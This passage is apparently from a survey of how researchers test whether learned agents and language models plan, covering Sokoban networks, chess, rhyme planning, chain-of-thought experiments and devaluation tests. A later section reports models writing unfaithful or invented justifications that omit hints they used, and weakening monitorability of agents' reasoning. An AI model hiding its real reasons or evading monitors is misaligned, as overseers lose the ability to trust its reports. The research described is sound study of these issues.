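An account of a mechanism should also predict when it will fail. The network learned on boards 10 squares wide, and on much larger ones its routes faded before the two ends could meet. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve a zigzag level 25 squares wide, up from 15. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they trained separately. They can't yet explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why slightly reshaping an obstacle or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the route it takes.

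### Looking ahead in chess

Sokoban suits DRC unusually well because the network's memory has the same shape as the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a program built to win at chess. Leela normally combines this network with tree search, but the researchers switched off the search, so the network picked each move in a single pass.

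"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles from a set of 900,000, keeping only those that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, to get positions that are hard to judge at a glance. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn separately.

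For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly so that Leela would choose a different first move. They ran Leela on the original board but replaced its activity at one square with the activity from the altered board. If Leela then gave the correct first move a lower probability, the original activity at that square had held information needed to choose the move. Replacing the activity at the third move's landing square in layer 10 cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Outside that square, the altered square and the first move's landing square, replacing the activity at the most sensitive square in each puzzle cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

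One link in Leela's network carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. It is one of about 1.5 million such links, yet removing it cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe on Leela's activity predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

These results support the claims that Leela represents a later move and that this representation affects its first move. The evidence is less complete than for DRC. Replacing activity removes information about the third move but doesn't substitute a different one, so the experiment can't show Leela switching to another plan. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares several. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

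Later work fills some of these gaps. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one sequence of moves, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences override its look-ahead. In such a case, an explanation tool that read the look-ahead would show a future that the agent had represented but didn't act on.

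### When a habit looks like a plan

A sceptic can object that future actions are readable from any sufficiently predictable agent. Suppose that the rules involve no chance and that the agent always takes the action its policy ranks highest. Its action $h$ steps from now is then

$$a_{t+h} = \pi\big(f_\pi^{\,h}(s_t)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the present state, including the agent's memory, and $f_\pi$ gives the state that follows when the agent acts on its policy. Applying $f_\pi$ a total of $h$ times gives the state $h$ steps later. The present state therefore settles every future action, and a powerful enough probe could work them out from any activity that records that state. In the corridor with the coin and the chest, a probe that knew only the agent's position could recite the rest of its walk.

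The size of the probe matters because a probe with 160 weights that sees only one square can't solve a Sokoban level, so the network must have computed most of the plan. Probes also perform poorly when given only the board, which supports the same conclusion.

But the network might predict its future route without using the prediction to choose its moves. DRC has a critic that estimates the reward still to come, and a forecast of the agent's habitual route would help it do so. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the critic does something like this by counting the active squares in the route channels. A probe could read a forecast made only for the critic just as easily, even though that forecast would have no effect on the agent's moves, so probing alone can't establish the third condition.

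One result from Bush and colleagues is hard to explain as a forecast of habits. When they gave the network boards with boxes and targets but no agent, it still produced routes from boxes to targets, even though there was no behaviour to predict. In some of these levels the routes later vanished, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The contrast between habits and plans is clearer in networks that look for the shortest round trip through a set of points. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, found that two such networks, POMO and AM, mostly follow a fixed pattern. POMO sweeps clockwise around its starting point and AM anticlockwise, and both keep moving between the outer and inner points. An observer who knows the pattern can forecast the general course of a trip without finding a plan in the network. The habit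 depends on training, since a version of POMO trained on clustered points moved inward and outward within each cluster instead.

A third network, LEHD, has no such fixed direction, but simple probes could read several of its future stops from its activity. The researchers worked out the route LEHD would take if it went to its second-choice next stop. They then strengthened the signals for the stops two to five steps ahead on that route, without changing the signals for either candidate for the next stop. LEHD's preference shifted towards the second choice, so its representation of later stops seems to affect its choice of the next one, as a plan would. The test doesn't show how LEHD judges one route against another, though.

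### When an edit only triggers a move

A successful edit may also be no more than a trigger for the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues provide a good example. They edited different groups of channels to make the agent take a different next action, and recorded how often this worked:

| Edited channels | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action only | 98.9–99.7% |
| Box routes | 86.3% |
| Agent's route | 53.2% |

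The most effective edits were to channels that hold no plan. For comparison, edits based on earlier researchers' probes succeeded 82.5% of the time for box routes and 20.7% for the agent's route. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that those probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the route.

The long-route experiment by Bush and colleagues is harder to explain as a trigger, because the agent had to solve the whole level by a route it would normally avoid. But the "never" patterns stayed in place throughout, so the network may have treated those squares as blocked and found its way around them one move at a time. In the examples the researchers show, arrows also appeared along parts of the long route that nobody had edited, which suggests the network had formed a new route.

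Another of their experiments addresses the objection more directly. It used 200 levels like the corridor levels described above, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. In one version, the researchers edited only the square at the mouth of the corridor, not the box next to it, by adding the pattern for the agent stepping into that square later. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way and solved the level.

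The edit concerned a later step, and the agent changed its present move to make that step possible. Editing the box's direction in the same layer worked no better than using random patterns, although a signal that simply meant "push the box aside" should have been attached to the box. In the third layer, editing the box worked much better than editing the corridor. Bush and colleagues take this to mean that the network detects a conflict between its routes around the second layer and changes the box's route afterwards.

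### Less predictable games

Sokoban, chess and the routing problems all have deterministic rules, although a chess player faces an opponent. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC agent on *Mini PacMan*, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Each episode has a new maze and a random number of ghosts, and a power pill lets the agent eat the ghosts for 20 turns.

The researchers first tried the probe that had worked in Sokoban, which predicts where the agent will step at any time before the end, but it found little. Probes limited to the next 16 steps did better, and the squares they picked out often formed a path to a pill or an edible ghost. These paths changed much more from move to move than the routes in Sokoban. The researchers call the results very preliminary, and they made no edits to test whether the paths affect what the agent does.

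The probes also couldn't have revealed a contingent plan. They were trained on the paths the agent actually took, and they give one prediction for each square. Like the belief map of the hall with two doors, they could mark two paths without showing which ghost movements would lead the agent to take each one.

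## Plans inside language models and in their written reasoning

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment, given the text so far. The text is the state, each new word is an action, and the model's probabilities for the next word are its policy. An imagined future can be a word the model will write later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line. If the model controls an agent, it can be a later action, such as a turn in a maze. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text may contain an explicit plan. An observer can read the plan but still has to find out whether the model acts on it.

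### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised a sensible line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or picked "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

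The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that each respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit".

The researchers could also insert a word of their own. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" inserted at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit" inserted, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. When the researchers tried such an edit at other positions in the carrot couplet, it had no effect.

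This resembles the Sokoban experiment in which an edit to a later step made the agent push a box out of the way first. Here the edit changed the planned word, and the model changed the words leading up to it to fit. A signal that only triggered the next word wouldn't do that. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The "habit" features suggest that the model had an alternative available, but the edits don't show how it chose between the two.

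### Predictable words and planned words

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn this kind of result into a definition. They call planning *latent* when the model doesn't write it out. Given a text of $n$ words, the model must have an internal representation of some target word or concept $t$, and the representation must have two effects:

- *Forward planning*: it causes the model to write $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k > 1$, so the target isn't simply the next word.
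- *Backward planning*: it causes the model to write a context in which $t$ fits.

This is stricter than asking whether a probe can predict a later word. Suppose a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many future numbers from the model's activity, but the model only needs to add two each time, and the coming 12 has no influence on the 8 or the 10.

Forward planning alone isn't enough either. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so representing "Austin" didn't affect that choice.

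A model could meet the definition without comparing targets or predicting their results, like the agent at the fork that retrieves a recorded route and follows it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the open-weight Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). One task asked a model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" before writing the word that requires it. All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the 14-billion model did as well with "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the other two fell in between.

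The researchers found features for the planned word and edited them. Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making these features five times as strong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Amplifying random features didn't have this effect. The smaller models therefore seem to have an undeveloped version of the same mechanism. The edits made almost no difference when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default and needs no preparation.

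When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, the "accountant" features had a much weaker effect on "an". Much of their influence therefore passes through other features, including ones for choosing an article, which counts against the simpler explanation that they push directly towards "an". Another simpler explanation is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the larger models also chose the verb to suit a number they hadn't yet written. However, both tasks involve looking only about one word past the next.

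Writing couplets requires looking further ahead, and the same models did little backward planning on this task. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. The researchers weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

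To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each rewritten line and checked whether the remaining words led into the new rhyme better than the original line did. They did not. When the researchers steered the model towards the new rhyme, it produced a matching word about equally often from either beginning. Usually, the model seemed to write most of the line freely, detect that the line was about to end, and then look back for the sound it had to match. In a small minority of couplets, features for an upcoming word such as "night" appeared early enough to set up a short phrase like "in the night".

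So Claude 3.5 Haiku chose rhymes in advance and wrote lines to reach them, at least in some poems, while the Qwen models mostly improvised. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to plan. The model predicts each word of an existing text, and if it wrongly predicts "a", the text still supplies "an" before the next prediction. A model that learns by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from the words it chose. Hanna and Ameisen's results are therefore a poor guide to much larger models, or to models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning.

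### A rhyme that is readable but unused

A probe can find a future rhyme at a point where the model does not use it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from three open-weight families: Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme better from activity at the line break than at the first word after it. In ordinary text, probes predicted the word eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the models seem to store information about later words only when the task requires it.

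Ma and Rui then ran each model on pairs of lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activity at one position from one run into the other, and counted how often the completed couplet rhymed with the other word. These are the results when they copied every layer at that position:

| Model | Copied at the last word of the line | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
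| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Copying the activity at the last word changes the rhyme whether or not the model has already chosen one, because it is much like telling the model that the line ended in "fear". Copying at the line break is more informative, and it worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where copying a single layer changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. At around layer 30 of 62, the rhyme stops depending on the activity at the last word and starts depending on the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Copying only the activity that passes through those heads gave about 90% of the single-layer effect.

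The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. An explanation tool that probed the line break could display a "planned rhyme" for both Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, but editing the activity there would change the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

*What's the plan?* reports that steering can change a later rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. According to Ma and Rui, the paper places the planning site of most open models up to 30 billion parameters at the last word of the line. The two studies seem to agree about where edits work but differ over whether an effect at the last word counts as planning. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, it does only if the edit also changes how the model prepares for the rhyme.

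The result for Gemma-3-27B has the same gap, because Ma and Rui counted final rhymes but didn't test whether the rest of the line prepared for them. They used only five pairs of lines. They also say it remains open whether the model reads the line-break information in normal use or only responds to it when somebody inserts it.

### What happens next in a story

To study lookahead beyond the next few words, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open-weight models write 500 long stories each. Another model marked 23,355 main events and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, a relationship between characters, or the outside world. The researchers then tested whether probes applied at the end of each event could predict the labels of later ones.

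For at least four events ahead in every model, the probes beat a baseline that used only how common each label was. But some of a story's future can be predicted from its text. If two characters have just quarrelled, their relationship will probably change, and a probe could predict that even if the model hadn't decided on it. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on numerical summaries of the text so far. The probes clearly beat both main text-only predictors for the next event but not for any event after that. The evidence that the models hold information about the future beyond what can be predicted from the text is therefore limited to the next event.

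They also pushed activity in OLMo-3.1-32B, an open-weight model, towards or away from the pattern that predicted a relationship event, doing so at every word of the story. At one strength, pushing towards the pattern raised the average share of such events by about 17 percentage points, and pushing away lowered it by about 24. The probes had worked best in Gemma-4-31B, but pushing in either direction made such events rarer at higher strengths, and much of the text degenerated.

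The OLMo result is weaker evidence of planning than the rhyme result, because making the same edit to the model's activity throughout a story could lead the model to write more about relationships without changing any plan. Jung and colleagues say their findings are compatible with planning but don't require it. A researcher could test for a plan by editing the activity only once, at the end of one event, and checking whether the model starts preparing for a different event later on.

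### Upcoming moves in a maze

For a language model that acts as an agent, the future to look for is a series of actions. Arghal and colleagues, whose probe reconstructed GPT-OSS-20B's picture of a maze, also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. They trained decoders on activity from just before the model began its written reasoning and just before it gave its first move. Each decoder had to predict all ten moves at once. A decoder that predicted them in order could have inferred from its own prediction of "right, right" that another "right" was likely, and so produced a plan that wasn't in the model.

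The best decoder got the first move right 66.49% of the time after reasoning, up from 41.5% before. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time before reasoning, and less often afterwards. Random guessing among four directions would get one move right 25% of the time and all five about 0.1% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from representing a rough longer route towards representing the immediate action. The probe's reconstruction of the maze also got worse after reasoning, which is consistent with their suggestion.

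The 7.3% is less impressive when compared with a better-informed guess. If the goal is down and to the right, and every correct move goes in one of those two directions, a decoder that picks between them at random would get all five moves right $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of the time. The model's activity does contain some information about where the goal is, so the decoder may have recovered a general direction of travel, perhaps with a few details of the walls, rather than a route the model had planned.

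Most of the model's moves fit the reconstructed maze, and the fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal. This makes it plausible that the model acts on something like the reconstructed map. But the map and the moves could also match because both reflect the prompt, even if the model chose its moves using information other than the map.

Interventions could distinguish these explanations, but so far they haven't. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of mazes that differed in where the agent or the goal was, so that each maze had a different best move. They then copied the model's activity from one maze to the other. Copying one layer at a time didn't change the chosen move in any of 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, when done either at the text describing the maze or immediately before the answer.

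Replacing all the activity for the maze description has much the same effect as showing the model a different maze, and replacing all the activity just before the answer more or less copies the other run's answer, so the successful edits don't reveal a plan. The failed edits don't rule one out, since the information may be spread over several layers. The experiment also changed positions in the maze rather than the decoded moves themselves.

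This evidence is therefore weaker than what Bush and colleagues have for their Sokoban agent. When they changed the agent's internal representation of its route, it took a longer one. For GPT-OSS-20B, nobody has yet changed the fourth move in a decoded plan and seen the model adjust the first three.

### Does the agent act on what it writes?

The text a model writes before it answers or acts, called its *chain of thought*, is much easier to edit. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) point out in *Computation, Not Memory* that this text can serve as a calculation needed for the next action, as notes for later, or as a description of a decision it didn't cause.

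They built a small file-management task to separate these roles. The agent should archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. Sometimes it gets a notice that a file's lock has changed, without the new setting, so it has to work out the setting from the history. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned first, about 2% did. In a separate test on saved histories, replacing the reasoning with an equal length of dots gave no clear benefit, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

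To see whether the action followed the reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. They then gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other history in the pair.

| History | Reasoning supplied | Pairs in which Qwen3-8B moved the file |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Written for unlocked | 45 |
| Locked | Written for locked | 0 |
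| Locked | Written for unlocked | 43 |

Switching the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the decision in at most two pairs. The written reasoning therefore had a strong effect on the action, even when the rest of the text contradicted it.

In another edit, the researchers changed only the statements about whether the file was locked, and the decision changed in just one pair. The agent seems to follow the text's conclusion about what to do and ignore the stated fact once that conclusion is written. The fact may still have mattered earlier, when the model was writing the conclusion. But a tool that highlighted "the file is unlocked" as the direct reason for the move would be misleading, because that sentence hardly affects the move.

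The swaps show that written reasoning can guide an action, but not that the reasoning compares possible actions, since the agent would also follow a text that simply ended with an instruction to move the file. The effect also varies between models. Swapped reasoning redirected the newer Qwen3.5-9B when the lock had stayed the same, but changed little when the lock had switched since the start.

Older reasoning can mislead both the agent and an observer. In 75 histories, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later notice reported that the lock had changed. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with its earlier notes in view and in 10 without them. When it had the notes and also reasoned again before acting, it moved the file in 21 cases. An observer who wants to know what an agent is doing now should therefore give more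 weight to the reasoning just before the action than to a plan from the start of the task.

### Removing the plan

*From Plan to Action* (2026) removes parts of a plan given to coding agents. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, write a patch, and check that it works. Agents did worse with a phase left out than with no plan at all, so the plan does affect behaviour. But agents without a plan still showed traces of the standard phases. If an agent states the plan "reproduce, patch, check" and then carries it out, the match is weak evidence that the plan guided it, because the agent may have learned that routine in training.

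That agents do worse with an incomplete plan isn't clear proof that they were following it step by step, either. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, the model DeepSeek-R1 had trouble with both the coding problem and the software that connects it to its tools. An unfamiliar plan may disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with the missing step's purpose.

In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), the agent writes its own plan and carries on with its task. The researchers then replay the same run with the plan removed and compare the model's internal activity at each step. A difference shows that the plan's presence affects the activity, but not necessarily that its content does, because removing the plan also shortens the text and shifts the position of everything after it. Replacing the plan with filler of equal length, or with a shuffled version, would help separate these effects. The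 replay also keeps the agent's later messages, which may repeat parts of the plan. It discards whatever the model would have written without the plan, so it can't show whether the agent would have acted differently.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A written plan may guide an action without revealing why the model adopted it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models test questions with a hint about the answer and checked whether the models mentioned the hint when the hint changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often invented justifications for those answers.

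Written steps that leave out a hint may still have played a part in the answer. Exame also describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can influence the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. "Faithful" covers at least two questions here. The file-swapping experiment addresses whether the text affects the answer, and the hint test addresses whether the text discloses everything that affected the answer.

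A model's later account of how it reached an answer is even weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had correctly added 36 and 59. The model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Internally, it had instead estimated the sum along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the results.

Plausible reasoning can also mislead a reader checking for bad behaviour. Exame reports that OpenAI tested how well one of its models, GPT-6.2 Astra, could detect violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not say how many cases it tested or explain why detection got worse, so the result does not justify ignoring written reasoning in general. In other published tests, reading the reasoning exposed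 problems that the actions alone did not.

### Hard problems without written working

The value of written reasoning depends partly on whether a model needs it. Monitors for AI agents commonly read the text that an agent uses to plan its actions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

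One of these properties is that hard problems require visible working. The institute tested how hard the mathematics problems could be before models needed to write out steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

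A model that solves a problem silently isn't necessarily planning, since it may recognise a familiar type of problem or calculate without comparing courses of action. But the result makes the absence of a written plan weaker evidence that a model didn't plan. It also limits what we can infer from the file-management task, where much smaller models made many more mistakes without written reasoning. A more capable model might manage the same files without writing anything, so any plan it did write might influence its actions much less. Researchers would have to repeat the swaps on that model to find out.

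## Tests that change the reward or the goal

An experimenter can also learn how an agent chooses by changing what its actions lead to. At the fork, the searching agent and the table agent both turn right for a distant reward of 10, so ordinary attempts cannot distinguish them. If the experimenter removes the reward and both agents keep walking the whole route, both will eventually learn to turn left. The experimenter therefore shows them the change only at the end of the route. Each agent starts in the last cell of the right branch, makes the final move and gets nothing. Then the experimenter puts it back at the fork.

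As with the emptied chest in the corridor, the two agents now behave differently. The searching agent compares 1 with 0 and turns left at once. The table agent's entry for the right turn is still 7.29, so it makes three fruitless walks before the correction reaches the fork. The first choice is the informative one because the agent makes it before learning anything more.

Two other agents would also turn left at once, although neither plans at the fork. One replays the route in a world model between attempts, so its stored value for the right turn falls before it returns to the fork. The other has a successor representation, a store of expected future visits, and multiplies its stored figure for the last move, 0.729, by the new reward of zero. An immediate left turn is therefore good evidence that the agent can connect the right turn with news about a distant reward, but not that it does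 so by planning when it chooses.

### Devaluation in animals

The idea comes from animal psychology, where researchers call the test *outcome devaluation*. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a typical version. An animal learns to press two levers, each of which delivers food pellets of a different flavour. Away from the levers, the experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness. Finally, the animal gets the levers back, but they no longer deliver food. An animal that chooses by outcome should prefer the lever for the flavour it still likes, while an animal acting from habit should treat the levers alike, since both earned reward in training.

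Experimenters withhold the food during the test because an animal that tasted the unpleasant pellets again could learn to avoid that lever by trial and error. The second lever is a control, since illness or the lack of food might make the animal press less in general. Animals tend to pass the test early in training, but after long training under suitable conditions they can become insensitive to devaluation.

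### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that repeats this kind of challenge on every trial (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). A person first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. In either state, the person then chooses between two more options, each of which may pay money. The chances of reaching each state stay fixed, but the chance that each final option pays drifts between 25% and 75%.

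The rare transitions separate two kinds of learner. Suppose somebody chooses A, lands in *b* against the odds, and wins. A *model-free* learner, which learns from reward without predicting where its actions lead, becomes more likely to choose A again. A *model-based* learner uses a world model to work out what each option is worth. If the win raises its estimate for *b* by 0.2, the value of A rises by $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ and the value of B by $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$. The learner becomes more likely to switch to B. The full set of predicted tendencies is:

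| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

The 17 participants, who each completed 201 trials, showed a mixture of the two patterns. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that combined both kinds of value, and the median weight on the model-based values was 39%. They also point out that a planner's predictions could train a model-free system, which would store the planner's recommended actions and carry them out later without planning.

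*Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a related experiment in which rewards were revealed later rather than changed. Participants first learned where their initial choices led, and were then told what the second-stage states were worth. The review argues that only model-based control could produce good choices immediately, though the influence of model-based control soon declined. But an agent with a successor representation could also make those first choices, by combining its stored predictions of future state visits with the announced rewards.

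### Habits that pass for planning

Akam and colleagues built simulated agents that show the planner's pattern without looking ahead. They used a simpler task, with common transitions 80% of the time and only one action in each second-stage state. One state paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped every 50 trials. One of the agents settled on four responses:

- After a reward in *a*, choose A.
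- After a reward in *b*, choose B.
- After no reward in *a*, choose B.
- After no reward in *b*, choose A.

If this agent chooses A, lands in *b* and wins, it switches to B, as a planner would, but without predicting where B leads. Switching works because a win in *b* is a sign that *b* is currently the better state.

An experimenter can tell this agent from a planner because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's estimates reflect several earlier trials. A second agent is harder to tell from a planner. It gathers evidence over many trials about which state is currently better, and has a fixed response to each conclusion. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish it from a planner by testing which model fitted its choices best, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, and they expect the comparison to be harder with real data.

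The simpler task also produced a false sign of planning in an ordinary model-free agent. When its estimates are good, such an agent is more likely to choose the better option and to repeat that choice. The better option more often produces a reward after a common transition or no reward after a rare one. These outcomes therefore tend to come before repeated choices, as they do for a planner, even though the agent ignores the transitions. Adding a term for whether the last choice was correct removed the false sign.

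Akam and colleagues doubt that such habits explain most of the human results, since people usually complete only about 200 trials and hear about the task's structure beforehand. This argument is much weaker for artificial agents, which can train for millions of steps. Training may also not reward planning. In the original task, the simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds that planning brings no gain in that task. In the simpler task, the planner did better than the simple model-free agent, winning 64.9% of trials compared with 59.4%, but the agent with four fixed responses also beat the ordinary model-free agents.

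Artificial networks have learned the planner's pattern of choices without a world model. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a recurrent network (one with a memory) trained with a model-free actor-critic method. In each episode of a two-step task, one second-stage state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs, from which it had to learn which state was better. Its choices fitted the model-based pattern perfectly. *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018), by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, later proposed that part of the brain works similarly. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists the emergence of model-based behaviour in the two-step task among the findings that the 2018 model explains.

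The 2016 paper suggests that the network is a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation, as in the simulations by Akam and colleagues, and doesn't conclude that it plans. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) supports this reading by finding that the activity of such networks acts as a belief state, a running estimate of facts about the task that the agent can't observe directly. A network that estimates which state is better needs only a learned response to that estimate.

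One remedy is to change the transitions as well as the rewards, so that A sometimes leads mostly to *b*. A fixed rule such as "after a reward in *b*, choose B" then stops working, while a planner that keeps track of the transitions can adjust. Akam and colleagues suggested this change, and *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used it.

### The LoCA test

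van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted the idea for reinforcement learning agents. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Around T1 is a one-way boundary, and an agent that crosses it can't get back out. The test has three phases:

1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent trains across the whole environment until its estimates settle, and learns to head for T1 from most places.
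2. T1 now pays only 1. The agent starts every attempt inside the boundary, so it experiences nothing but the area around T1.
3. The agent trains across the whole environment again. At intervals, the researchers pause its learning, start it roughly midway between the end points, and measure how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

An ideal model-based agent heads for T2 from the first measurement. For other agents, van Seijen and colleagues add up the shortfall:

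$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of attempts that reach T2 at measurement $i$, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between measurements.

A model-based agent and a model-free agent can learn a task from scratch at similar speeds and still perform differently on the LoCA test. In a small grid world, the researchers slowed a model-based agent by adding irrelevant information to its observations. When it learned the new task from scratch, its regret was about 33,000, compared with 30,000 for Sarsa, a model-free relative of Q-learning. After the first two phases of the LoCA test, the model-based agent's regret was zero and Sarsa's was about 15,000.

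The researchers then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. MuZero's lowest regret was about 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero searches a tree of futures before every move, so we know it plans, but it did not adapt immediately. A regret above zero is therefore not evidence that an agent is reactive.

An agent with a one-step world model would fail at the fork for a similar reason. It predicts that a right turn leads to the first cell, reads that cell's outdated value of 8.1, and turns right. MuZero looks further ahead, but it also relies on stored values where its search stops, and the end points in Mountain Car were 80 to 120 steps away.

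### Why model-based agents failed

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) found two weaknesses in this measure. When chance affects outcomes, even the best policy sometimes reaches the wrong end point, so an adaptive agent isn't guaranteed zero regret. The size of the regret is also hard to interpret, because almost any learning agent can improve once it trains across the whole environment again.

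Their simplified version only classifies agents as adaptive or not adaptive. An agent is adaptive if its average reward is close to that of the best policy in the first phase, and again in the second, while its training is still confined to the area around T1. The researchers measure this reward from starting points across the whole environment. The third phase becomes an optional check that the agent can learn the new task at all. They don't classify an agent that never masters the first phase.

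They first tried three simple model-based agents in a grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. All three did equally well in the first phase, but only one adapted. It used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states, so what it learned about T1 could spread to other states. Another updated only the value of the state it was in, so what it learned stayed in the area around T1. The third used a model that predicted two steps ahead on the assumption that the agent would keep following its old policy.

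A successor representation has the same flaw as that third model. From the middle of the grid, the visits it predicts lead to T1 even after a first step towards T2, because the old policy would have turned back. The LoCA test can therefore detect this flaw in an agent that passes the test at the fork, where no decisions remain after the first turn.

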